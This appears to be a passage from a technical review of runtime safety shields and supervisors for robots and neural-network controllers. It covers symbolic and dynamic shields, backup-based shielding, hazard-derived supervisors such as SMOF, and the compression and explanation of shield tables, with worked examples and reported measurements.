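| 0.08 | 0.25 rad | 15,700 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
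| 0.06 | 0.20 rad | 34,900 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

In tests on 70 random navigation tasks, the dynamic shields were almost always faster than full recomputation at every step, which took up to five times as long on the finest grid. But adapting a shield can still take far longer than the 0.1 seconds between actions in the robot's model. A real robot would have to wait for its shield, or the engineers would have to use a model with longer steps.

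The shield must also stay valid as the robot's view changes. Corsi and colleagues handle this by treating everything outside the visible square as an obstacle. Any new obstacle the robot discovers as it moves forward is therefore in an area the shield already treated as blocked.

This argument is weaker for the ground behind the robot, which also counts as blocked once it drops out of view. The simulated robot can turn within a radius of 0.1 units, so it hardly needs that ground. A long vehicle in a narrow lane might need that ground to reverse out.

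The method works only for obstacles that don't move. In some simulations the robot also got stuck, which doesn't violate a safety specification but does keep the robot from completing its task.

Anand and colleagues use stored rules to adapt a shield when a goal changes or an actuator fails. Their tool analyses the whole game once and sorts the important actions into groups. The controller must never take some actions, must eventually stop taking others, and must keep taking actions from a third group if it keeps returning to the states where they are available. These rules allow more than one plan, so the shield can often adapt without being synthesised again. However, the tool still needs the full state graph at the start.

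### Symbolic shields for numbers

A symbolic shield works with exact numbers, so its designers don't need to divide their range into cells. The synthesis tool replaces each comparison in the specification with a yes-or-no variable and determines which combinations of answers are possible. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, give a small example in which the environment chooses an integer x at each step and the shield then chooses an integer y. There are two requirements:

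- If x < 2, then y must be greater than 1 at the next step.
- If x ≥ 2, then y must be less than x at the same step.

Both numbers have infinitely many possible values, but the specification contains only three comparisons (x < 2, y > 1 and y < x), whose answers have 2³ = 8 combinations. The environment's choice determines which of them the shield can produce:

| Environment's choice | Combinations available to the shield |
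|---|---|
| x < 2 | y > 1 and y ≥ x; y ≤ 1 and y < x; y ≤ 1 and y ≥ x |
| x = 2 | y > 1 and y ≥ x; y ≤ 1 and y < x |
| x > 2 | y > 1 and y < x; y > 1 and y ≥ x; y ≤ 1 and y < x |

If the environment can cause a violation with x > 2, it can also cause one with x = 2, because x = 2 leaves the shield with fewer options. Only two cases remain, so the infinite game becomes a small finite one that ordinary synthesis tools can solve. Its size depends on the comparisons and time steps in the specification, not on the range of the numbers.

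In this example, no shield exists if y must be an integer. The environment can choose x = 1 and then x = 2. At the second step, the first choice requires y > 1 and the second requires y < 2, but no integer satisfies both. If y could be any real number, the shield could always choose 1.5. Rounding values to a grid can therefore make synthesis fail even though a shield exists for the real numbers.

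When no shield exists, Rodríguez and colleagues want designers to receive a short explanation. A complete strategy for the environment would also prove that none exists, but it can be too large to understand. Their tool therefore searches for the shortest way to force a violation. For two steps, it uses a solver to check whether values x₀ and x₁ exist such that every choice of y₀ and y₁ violates a requirement. If no such values exist, it tries three steps, then four, and so on.

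Such an explanation is unconditional, meaning the environment's moves don't depend on what the shield does. Sometimes the environment can win only by reacting to the shield. In another example from Rodríguez and colleagues, the environment needs four steps to force a violation unconditionally but only two if it can react. To win in two steps, it first chooses x = 7. If the shield answers with a negative y, the specification requires y > 9 at the next step, and the environment chooses x = 10, which requires y < 10. If the first y is zero or more, the specification requires y ≤ 9 next, and the environment chooses x = 18, which requires y > 18.

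The explanations can help designers find an unrealistic assumption. Rodríguez and colleagues describe a drone whose collision shield can't exist because of wind. An unconditional explanation shows that the wind in the model is strong enough to push the drone into an obstacle whatever the drone does. A conditional one shows the wind changing direction between steps in ways that counter the drone's moves. If real wind can't turn that quickly, the designers can exclude this behaviour from the model and try again. The guarantee then holds only if the wind behaves as they assumed.

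In tests on eight industrial specifications, each in two versions, the tool took 3 to 7 seconds to translate the numbers into yes-or-no variables. Searching for unconditional explanations up to 100 steps long took another 8 to 14 seconds. Searching for conditional explanations up to 10 steps long took 6 to 89 minutes, and at 20 steps the tool gave no result for half of the specifications.

The translation is guaranteed to work only for a restricted class of specifications. Rodríguez and colleagues leave for future work logics that carry richer data from one step to the next. A shield can easily check whether a robot's present position plus its proposed move hits an obstacle, because both numbers belong to the same step. Expressing that the robot's present speed will keep it moving three steps later is harder.

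### One proof for many parameter values

A proof can replace a table of states if it covers a whole family of systems. For example, suppose a vehicle holds its speed v for one control period T and then brakes with a deceleration of at least B. It travels vT + v²/(2B) before it stops, so a shield may allow speed v if the distance to the obstacle is greater than

vT + v²/(2B).

The same argument holds for every positive v, T and B. At 10 m/s, with T = 0.1 seconds and B = 5 m/s², the vehicle needs more than 1 + 10 = 11 metres. If the road is wet and B falls to 2.5 m/s², it needs more than 1 + 20 = 21 metres. The shield only has to insert the new value of B into the formula, without computing a new winning region.

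Corsi and colleagues mention *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), by Feng, Zhu and colleagues, as a method that adapts a shield when the system learns more about its environment. Someone still has to find a suitable rule and prove it, and the guarantee also depends on the estimated parameters. If the estimate of a vehicle's braking power is too high, the rule allows it to drive too fast, even though the proof is correct.

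### Short programs as shields

The formula in a shield can also come from an automatic search. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, present a method called Aegis that produces shields of only a few lines. One of them supervises a neural network that stabilises a quadcopter (a drone with four rotors), using the tilt angle η and the angular velocity ω. It calculates a safe command

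κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω

and compares it with the network's command c. If the two differ by more than 0.59, the shield sends κ to the motors, and otherwise it sends c. For η = 0.5 and ω = 0.2, the safe command is −0.498. The shield would replace a command of 0.3, which is 0.798 away, but allow −0.1, which is only 0.398 away.

Aegis starts with a program that has this structure but no numbers. To find the two coefficients, it proposes values, looks for a situation in which they fail, and uses the failure to improve them. A separate search chooses the threshold that minimizes unnecessary interventions.

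Shi and colleagues compare Aegis with an earlier method, VRL. For the same quadcopter, VRL's shield predicts the next state and evaluates a 15-term polynomial there. If the result is positive, the state is unsafe, and the shield uses the command from its own linear controller instead. The polynomial is a barrier certificate, a formula that marks the boundary of a region in which the linear controller can keep the system safe.

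Shi and colleagues report that Aegis's shields corrected every unsafe command from the neural networks. On average, VRL's shields needed 2.2 times as much computing time and 3.9 times as much memory as Aegis's, and intervened 1.5 times as often.

A program this short can't describe every winning region accurately. The Aegis shield compares each command with κ's instead of checking directly whether the next state is dangerous, so it blocks any command that differs too much, even if the quadcopter is stable and the command is harmless. The shield lets through every command within 0.59 of κ's, so the safety proof has to cover those commands as well as κ's own.

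### One recovery plan instead of a winning region

The linear controllers in Aegis and VRL act as backups for the neural network, as the verified controller does in the Simplex architecture. In Simplex, engineers usually determine in advance where the backup takes over. Model predictive shielding instead checks during operation whether the backup could still recover.

Before each action, the shield simulates taking the proposed action once and then switching to the backup. If the backup brings the system to a state in which it can stay safe forever, such as standing still, the shield allows the action and stores this recovery plan. Otherwise, it blocks the action and follows the plan it stored at the previous step.

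The system needs only one checked plan at any time. The engineers make sure a plan exists at the start. After that, each step either produces a new plan or follows the old one, so the system always has a safe way to stop. The shield never has to compute what would happen in states the system doesn't visit.

Suppose the corridor robot carries fragile goods, so its backup brakes gently. The backup lowers the speed by one, holds it for a step, and repeats this until the robot stops. From speed 3, the robot moves 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 cells before it stops, compared with 2 + 1 = 3 cells if it brakes as hard as it can. From speed v, the gentle backup needs v(v − 1) cells. The proposed action covers another v cells, so the shield allows speed v only if the distance is greater than v(v − 1) + v = v².

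| New speed | Distance required by the full shield | With the gentle backup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1 cell | more than 1 cell |
| 2 | more than 3 cells | more than 4 cells |
| 3 | more than 6 cells | more than 9 cells |

At distance 8 and speed 2, the full shield lets the robot accelerate because it could still brake hard enough afterwards. The shield with the gentle backup blocks this because it tests only one way of recovering. Under that shield, the robot can never drive at speed 3, because the greatest distance in the corridor is 9.

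The same reasoning applies to any backup. Every state from which the backup can recover belongs to the winning region, but some states in the winning region may require a different manoeuvre. In any state, a backup-based shield therefore never allows more actions than the most permissive shield. The two are equally permissive if the backup recovers whenever recovery is possible, as hard braking does in the corridor. In an open warehouse, a robot that could avoid an obstacle only by swerving would count as unsafe if its backup could only brake.

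The saving grows with the size of the model. Each check for the corridor robot simulates at most six moves, even if 20 irrelevant doors raise the number of states to about 42 million.

One simulation is enough only if the model predicts exactly what will happen. If each of the six moves had three possible outcomes, there would be 3⁶ = 729 trajectories, and the shield would have to check all of them or calculate a region that contains them. Li and Bastani (2020) address systems with random disturbances in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*.

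### Running the shield only where the network may fail

Even after it is built, a shield can slow a controller down considerably. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in two simulated navigation tasks with symbolic shields like those described above. In Particle World, where an agent moves through a plane with obstacles, computing decisions took 31 to 40 times as long with the shield as with the neural network alone, although the shield changed only 5 to 11% of the actions. In Mapless Navigation, where a robot drives through an unknown area using only its own sensors, the shield made computing decisions four to five times slower.

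Corsi and colleagues therefore look for situations in which the network is certain to act safely, so that the shield can remain switched off:

1. A fast tool divides the network's possible inputs into regions and uses samples to estimate which ones are safe.
2. Marabou, a program that verifies neural networks, tries to prove that the network is safe in each of these regions. If it finds a counterexample, the region counts as unsafe.
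3. Another program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 on average in Particle World. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
4. The tool can describe the merged regions with a logical formula.
5. During operation, the shield runs only if the current input lies in one of these regions.

The researchers left out step 4 when they measured the savings, because the formula was slightly slower than checking the regions directly.

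For each task, the five best of more than 250 trained networks were selected. In Particle World, none of the five caused a collision in 100 random trials, but the verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them. Good test results alone would therefore not have justified leaving out the shield.

| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| share of steps with the shield running | 29–45% | 1–62% |
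| computing time with a permanent shield, relative to the network alone | 31–40 times | 4.4–4.8 times |
| computing time with the selective shield | 13–22 times | 1.5–3.6 times |

For three networks in Mapless Navigation, the shield ran in fewer than 4% of steps, but computation still took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as with the network alone. Most of the extra time probably comes from checking whether the input lies in a dangerous region.

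For Particle World, the verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per network on a computing cluster. Corsi and colleagues skipped it for Mapless Navigation to save time, so the guarantee there is only probabilistic, because a region that looked safe in the samples may still contain an unsafe input.

This method doesn't work with a black-box controller, because the verifier needs access to the network. Retraining the network invalidates the map of safe regions, so the shield has to run at every step until a new map is ready.

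A verifier that proves only that the network never causes an immediate collision may classify an input as safe even though the chosen action makes a later collision unavoidable. For systems with momentum, the verifier has to prove that the network chooses only actions the shield would allow, so engineers still need the shield's rule or winning region. Verification-guided shielding therefore reduces the work during operation but adds work beforehand.

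### Guarantees and costs compared

| Method | Guarantee | Offline cost | Online cost | Permissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fewer variables, new coordinates | full if the tool finds every transition; sampling may miss some | synthesis on a smaller grid, 10 seconds or less in the examples | one conversion and one lookup | most permissive on the new grid |
| looking only at the near future | lasting only if the horizon covers the longest recovery | little or none | a search of nearby states | high, if the horizon is long enough |
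| dynamic shields | full for obstacles that don't move | 3 to 19 minutes | up to a few seconds per step | most permissive on the grid, but unseen ground counts as blocked |
| symbolic shields | full for a restricted class of specifications | depends on the specification, not on the range of numbers | 4 to 40 times the network's own computing time in two tasks | no loss from rounding |
| parametric proofs | full if the estimated parameters are correct | finding and proving a rule | one formula | depends on the rule |
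| short programs | full if the proof covers every command the program lets through | a search for a few numbers and a proof | one or two formulas | limited by the program's structure |
| backup controller checked by simulation | full if the model predicts the recovery correctly | designing a backup | one simulated recovery per proposed action | at most that of the full shield |
| verification-guided shielding | that of the shield, if the verification is complete | the shield plus 1.4 to 2.3 hours per network in one task | a region check, plus the shield in some steps | that of the shield |

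## What do engineers deploy, and can they inspect it?

Published supervisors range from hand-designed state machines with a few modes to synthesised tables with more than a million entries. A reviewer can read a state machine with four modes in a few minutes, but its safety may depend on distances, speeds and delays that the diagram doesn't show. A table that large is too long to read, although a tool can often shorten it a great deal without changing its decisions.

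### A supervisor with four modes

Shahna, Mustalahti and Mattila (2026), in *Robust Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework*, describe a hand-designed supervisor for a 6,000 kg off-road robot. A learned planner chooses the robot's accelerations, and a localisation program estimates its position from stereo cameras. Every 0.05 seconds, the supervisor checks the position estimate and selects one of four modes:

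- **Run**: the robot follows the learned planner.
- **Warning**: the supervisor scales down the commanded speed.
- **Brake**: the supervisor lowers the desired speeds to zero at fixed rates.
- **Safe-return**: the supervisor replaces the goal with a predefined inspection site and sends the robot there.

The supervisor tries to keep the robot inside a circle centred halfway between its starting point and its goal. The circle's radius is half the distance between the two points, plus a safety offset. The supervisor enters Warning when the robot's distance from the centre reaches 85% of the radius, and Brake when the robot comes within 0.10 metres of the edge. It also brakes if the position estimate jumps by more than 0.10 metres, the heading jumps by more than 0.10 radians, or the localisation program stops responding for more than half a second.

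The first goal on asphalt was 6.71 metres from the start, so the start and the goal were each half that distance, 3.35 metres, from the centre. With an offset of 1 metre, for example, O would be 4.35 metres, and the supervisor would enter Warning at 3.70 metres and Brake at 4.25. With an offset below 0.59 metres, the start and the goal would both be past the Warning threshold of 85% of O, so the robot would begin and end every trip of this length in Warning. Longer trips need a larger offset to avoid this.

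After braking, the supervisor latches: it moves to Safe-return and doesn't resume the original task by itself. This prevents control from passing back and forth between the learned planner and the brakes. The latch doesn't apply to Warning, so the robot can still alternate between Run and Warning.

Shahna and colleagues prove that the robot can't leave the circle unnoticed between two checks. If the measured position moves at a speed of at most c and the checks are T seconds apart, then until the next check

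E(t) ≤ E(last check) + cT.

The 0.10-metre guard band is therefore wide enough if cT is less than 0.10 metres. At the planner's top speed of 0.25 m/s, the robot covers 0.0125 metres between checks, which is one eighth of the guard band's width.

However, the argument covers only one interval between checks, and the robot takes much longer to stop. It brakes at 0.10 m/s², so from 0.25 m/s it travels 0.25² / (2 × 0.10), or about 0.31 metres. If it reached the guard band at full speed, heading straight outwards, it would end up about 0.2 metres outside the circle even if the supervisor reacted on time. To prevent this, Warning has to bring the speed below about 0.14 m/s before the robot reaches the band.

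The proof also applies to the robot's measured position rather than its true one. An assessment of the localisation program on this robot found a typical error of about 0.54 metres, more than five times the width of the guard band. The robot can also travel 0.125 metres, again more than the guard band's width, in the half second before the supervisor reacts to lost localisation.

The supervisor has four modes but many more states, because in Brake it also stores the desired speeds. At each check it lowers the linear speed by 0.005 m/s and the angular speed by 0.001 rad/s. With the planner's limits of 0.25 m/s and 0.15 rad/s, that gives 51 × 151 = 7,701 combinations of speeds for each turning direction. A reviewer doesn't need to list them, because both speeds only fall and so reach zero after at most 150 checks, or 7.5 seconds.

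Shahna and colleagues tested the supervisor by injecting one fault on asphalt and one on loose soil. Both times the robot braked and returned to within a centimetre of its starting point, according to its own position estimate. They say the tests show feasibility but don't guarantee safety in general. The test areas had no obstacles, the robot moved slowly, and engineers would have to retune the thresholds for any other robot.

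Formally verifying such a supervisor would not prove the whole system safe either. *Safe-ROS* (2025) presents an architecture in which a formally verified safety function monitors a robot and intervenes when necessary. The verified property covers only basic safety behaviour, and the architecture doesn't formally establish that the robot and its supervisor are safe together. *Safe-ROS* therefore calls for a wider safety argument that also defines safe states, recovery procedures and fault tolerance.

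### Deriving the rules from a list of hazards

The thresholds and reactions of a hand-designed supervisor are easier to justify if engineers derive them systematically. Machin, Guiochet and colleagues (2018), in *SMOF*, present a framework for doing this, which they developed at LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse. Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, explains and extends it. The method has five steps:

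1. Engineers analyse the robot's tasks to find hazards.
2. They turn each hazard that the supervisor could prevent into a safety invariant, a condition on measurable quantities that must always hold.
3. They build a small model for each invariant. It lists the ranges of the measurements, the catastrophic states that violate the invariant, and the interventions available to the supervisor.
4. A tool searches for a strategy, which assigns interventions to the warning states, the states from which the system could become catastrophic in one step.
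5. Engineers merge the models and check that the strategies don't conflict.

One invariant for a factory robot says that its arm must not be extended while its platform is moving too fast. Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016), in *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, model it with three speed ranges and two arm positions, which give only six states. If the speed changes by at most one range per step and the arm can move in the same step, the states are as follows:

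| Speed | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| slow | safe | safe |
| close to the limit | warning | warning |
| above the limit | warning | catastrophic |

Suppose the supervisor can only brake, and braking guarantees only that the speed won't rise in the next step. The supervisor then has to brake whenever the speed is close to the limit, even with the arm folded, because the arm might extend before a faster robot has slowed down. The robot can therefore never drive fast. Masson reports that braking alone does produce a safe but overly restrictive strategy for this invariant, and that a second intervention solves the problem. An interlock that keeps a folded arm folded would be enough, because the supervisor could then lock the arm at higher speeds and brake only when the arm is already extended.

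The tool detects this kind of restriction by checking permissiveness. The stricter form of the check requires that the robot can get from every non-catastrophic state to every other one. An irreversible emergency stop fails this check because the robot can't move again. The weaker form requires only that every non-catastrophic state is reachable from the initial state, so it accepts some irreversible stops. Neither form requires the strategy to be most permissive in the sense used for shields, so a strategy may block a harmless action as long as the robot can reach the same states another way.

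The models have to be small because the number of possible strategies grows quickly. Two interventions give four options in each warning state (neither, either one, or both), so three warning states have 4³ = 64 strategies. With three interventions and 20 warning states, there would be 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸. The tool avoids trying them all by abandoning a partial strategy as soon as a model checker shows that it can't succeed. According to Masson, the developers also tried to synthesise the rules by solving a game, as shield synthesis does, but gave it up because of its performance.

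Masson applied the framework to an airport robot that measures the brightness of runway lights at night, out of its operator's sight. LAAS-CNRS's *The 4mob Robot, a Case Study from Sterela* lists five invariants. The robot must not hit an obstacle, fall, enter a prohibited zone, exceed a certain speed, or travel far without a connection to its operator. The laboratory provides seven example models from this work and a consistency analysis.

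Merging the models for this analysis multiplies their state counts. Five models with six states each give up to 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations, which a model checker can still handle easily. As with split shields, the rules may conflict. Masson mentions a car that must brake because of the car ahead and accelerate because of the car behind.

Sometimes the search finds no satisfactory strategy. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* says the permissiveness requirement is often the cause, because its general form is very demanding. Masson's extensions identify which movements a safe strategy prevents, let engineers require only the movements the robot's tasks need, and suggest new interventions that would help.

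SMOF also requires a worst-case calculation of each safety margin that includes the system's dynamics and the time the supervisor takes to detect a problem and react. For the off-road robot at full speed, this would give a margin of at least 0.0125 + 0.31, or about 0.33 metres, instead of 0.10. A smaller margin would need a proof that Warning always slows the robot enough beforehand.

Engineers can also derive the modes. In *Online Safety Monitoring Using Safety Modes*, each mode specifies the permitted ranges of the most important variables for certain tasks. For example, a transport mode might permit high speeds but no arm movement, while a handling mode might permit arm movement only at low speed. One mode ranks above another if it is at least as permissive for every variable. Neither mode here ranks above the other, so before switching between them, a supervisor must make sure the robot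 satisfies the new mode's limits. The method uses this ordering to automatically build a model of the modes and their transitions.

Gleirscher's YAP (2020), a tool for designing supervisors from a risk assessment, combines the hazards in one model from the start. Each hazard becomes a risk factor, a small state machine that records whether the hazard is inactive, active or mitigated. The risk factors run in parallel, so five factors with three phases each have up to 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Engineers can exclude combinations that can't occur. Gleirscher and colleagues applied this approach to robots that work next to people, using the model checker PRISM to compare possible supervisors. Engineers can find interactions between hazards earlier with a combined model than with SMOF's separate models, but the combined model grows exponentially with the number of hazards.

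### Compressing a table without changing it

Neighbouring states or grid cells in a shield's table often allow the same actions, so most of the table is repetitive. The corridor robot, for example, has 40 states, but for each speed the allowed actions change at only a few distances. Merging neighbouring distances that allow the same actions leaves 14 blocks. A corridor ten times as long would have 400 states but still 14 blocks.

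*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to shields for systems with continuous variables. Uppaal Coshy synthesises a shield on a grid, and a companion algorithm called CAAP then merges the cells. CAAP starts with a small region and extends it in one direction at a time. It accepts an extension if all the cells in the region allow the same actions, the region doesn't overlap a finished one, and the extension doesn't cut a neighbouring region into a non-rectangular shape. When the region can't grow further, CAAP starts the next one.

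The result is a decision tree. Each branching point compares one variable with a constant, such as "velocity < 3", and each leaf lists the allowed actions. The tree allows exactly the same actions as the original table, but it may not be the smallest possible tree because CAAP never revises a finished region.

| Model | Cells | Regions | Cells per region | Synthesis time | Compression time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
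| bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 481 | 218 s | 53 s |
| voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 | 240 | 1,430 s | 21 s |
| random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 667 | 82 s | 1.5 s |
| water tank | 168 | 24 | 7 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |

Half of the cells in the ball's table describe a ball that has already stopped, so the table stores the same verdict 715,000 times. This repetition inflates the ball's compression ratio. Even without these cells, each remaining region would replace about 240 cells on average.

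The tree also saves less memory than you would expect from the number of regions. The ball has two possible actions, so a table with two bits per cell takes about 358 kilobytes. A tree with one leaf per region and 12 bytes per branching point would take about 36 kilobytes, a tenth as much. Its longest path would need at least 12 comparisons, while the table only requires calculating the cell's position and looking up one entry. The tree therefore suits an embedded computer with little memory, but it isn't necessarily faster.

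A binary decision diagram can compress the table too, and unlike a tree it stores identical parts only once. But comparing the ball's velocity with one threshold can take up to 11 bit tests, while a decision tree needs one comparison. Diagrams therefore suit supervisors with many yes-or-no conditions, such as the warehouse robot's, and trees suit supervisors that compare distances and speeds with thresholds.

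Applying either form after synthesis does not reduce the work of synthesis itself. Uppaal Coshy still has to analyse all 1.43 million cells before CAAP can merge them.

Compression also doesn't restore transitions that the tool missed while sampling. Brorholt and colleagues found no unsafe run in 10,000 simulations of each shielded model. For the ball, this gives 99% confidence that the probability of failure in a 120-second run is at most 0.053%. They obtained that figure with a controller trained under the compressed shield, the version an engineer would deploy.

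### Explaining a shield with small trees

Even an exact tree may be too large for a person to follow, so *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) divides the explanation into three levels. The method first calculates the risk of every action and sorts the states into four categories. In a safe state every action is acceptable, in a critical state only some are, and in a dangerous state none is, although no violation has occurred yet. In an unsafe state, a violation has occurred.

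Suppose a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and the driver asks why the car may not keep its speed:

1. The top-level tree explains the category: the state is critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
2. A second tree covers only the states in that branch. It explains that braking is the only safe action because the distance is below 5 metres.
3. An execution tree displays the consequences. Keeping the speed would bring the car to position 5, and from there even braking would lead to a collision within two steps.

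If the shield allows some risk, the execution tree collects the most probable paths to a violation until their total probability reaches the risk limit. In one example, a robot on slippery ice tries to move north, and the limit is 7.5%. The tree contains paths to a hole with a total probability of 8%, which is enough to justify blocking the move.

Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by the number of nodes in each tree, counting branching points and leaves. The highway models have two or three lanes, and the car's speed is fixed or variable. In the taxiing models, an aircraft must stay close to the centre line. The last column gives the average size of the second-level trees.

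| Model | Entries in the shield's table | Single tree | Top-level tree | Second-level tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| taxiing, first model | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| taxiing, second model | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

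The trees are far smaller than the tables, but most of that saving comes from replacing the table with a tree, rather than from splitting the tree into levels. Splitting helps greatly in the two highway models with variable speed and very little in the two with fixed speed. Individual trees can also be much larger than the average. With two lanes and variable speed, one second-level tree has 81 nodes, not much smaller than the single tree's 113. For the largest model, the appendix gives somewhat different sizes from the main table, with just under 70 nodes for the top-level tree and an average of 36 for the others.

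The levels work like nested states. The top-level tree identifies the situation, and a second-level tree describes only what happens there. This reduces how much a person has to read at once, but not necessarily the total. If 12 of the 29 leaves in a 57-node top-level tree each needed a second-level tree of average size (45.1 nodes), the trees would total 57 + 12 × 45.1, or about 598 nodes, more than the single tree's 555.

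Whether explanations stay small as the environment grows depends on how the hazards interact. Rieder and colleagues generated icy grids of up to 50 × 50 cells, where the robot might slip into a hole. The trees stayed small on even the largest grids when holes covered about 4% of the grid, but grew with the grid when holes covered about 20%, because several holes close together made it harder to separate critical from dangerous states.

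The tree's size also depends on which tests it can use. If the corridor robot's tree can only compare distance and speed with constants, it must distinguish the 14 blocks. If it can also test whether the distance exceeds the stopping distance after an action, one test per action is enough. The trees of Rieder and colleagues likewise use quantities that engineers supply, such as the distance to the nearest hole. For the largest highway model, they say that one more such quantity would make the top-level tree drastically smaller, but finding it takes detailed knowledge of the system.

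The explanations have not yet been tested with users, so it is unclear how well people understand them. A tree also explains only the model on which the tool computed the shield. With the largest highway model, shielded cars still crashed a few times during training because the model didn't match the simulator exactly. A reviewer could understand every branch of the tree and still miss such an error.

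### When compression changes the decisions

Aircraft collision avoidance provides a well-known example of inexact compression. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots or unmanned aircraft of a possible collision and recommend a manoeuvre. Its designers modelled the problem as a Markov decision process and stored the scores for each possible recommendation in a table. An early version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, needed a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for many existing aircraft computers.

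Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained neural networks to approximate the collision-avoidance table, which reduced storage by a factor of about 1,000. But a network can recommend a different manoeuvre from the table's, and testing sample inputs can't rule out errors on other inputs. The compressed supervisor, now itself a learned controller, therefore needed verification.

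Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed *Reluplex*, a predecessor of the verifier Marabou, and tested it on 45 such networks with 300 neurons each. They proved some of the desired properties and found counterexamples to others. These properties concerned single recommendations, such as what a network advises when the other aircraft is far away. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* and found collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors and another aircraft that only flew straight. Their result applies to the early prototype's networks, not to the ACAS X systems in service.

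### What to check again before deployment

After exact compression, a program can look up every cell in both the table and the tree and compare the allowed actions. For the bouncing ball, this takes 1.43 million comparisons. The program should also test values at the cell edges. In Uppaal Coshy, a cell includes its lower edge but not its upper one, so code that uses "≤" instead of "<" would assign some states to the wrong cell. Rounding numbers to save memory can cause the same error.

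A compressed shield that doesn't exactly match the original is still safe as long as it allows at least one action in every state of the winning region and never allows an action that the original blocks. For the corridor robot, raising the distance required for speed 3 from more than 6 cells to more than 7 makes the shield stricter but keeps it safe. Lowering it to more than 5 would let the robot choose speed 3 at distance 6, after which it couldn't avoid the wall. A single error rate for the whole table is therefore a poor measure of safety, because it counts wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed actions equally.

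When a tool generates code from a statechart, engineers have to check the program's timing and confirm that it follows the intended priority rules and processes the regions in the intended order. The off-road robot's supervisor runs every 0.05 seconds. If the generated program checked the position only every half second, the robot, moving at 0.25 m/s, could travel 0.125 metres between checks and cross the whole guard band, so the proof would no longer hold. At that speed, the longest acceptable interval is just under 0.4 seconds.

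For explanations, Rieder and colleagues compute the second-level trees while the system is running. On a laptop, this took between 1.3 and 3.6 seconds on average in the highway models, which is fast enough to answer an operator's question but too slow to do before every action. The shield therefore keeps using its table, and a separate program can compute the explanation.

A deployed shield needs a defined response to readings outside its table. Uppaal Coshy lets engineers treat everything outside the grid as safe or as unsafe, and by default it reports an error if a simulation leaves the grid. In the bouncing-ball model, treating the outside as unsafe produces a less permissive shield, which forbids hitting a ball that is already moving very fast because the hit could take it outside the grid.
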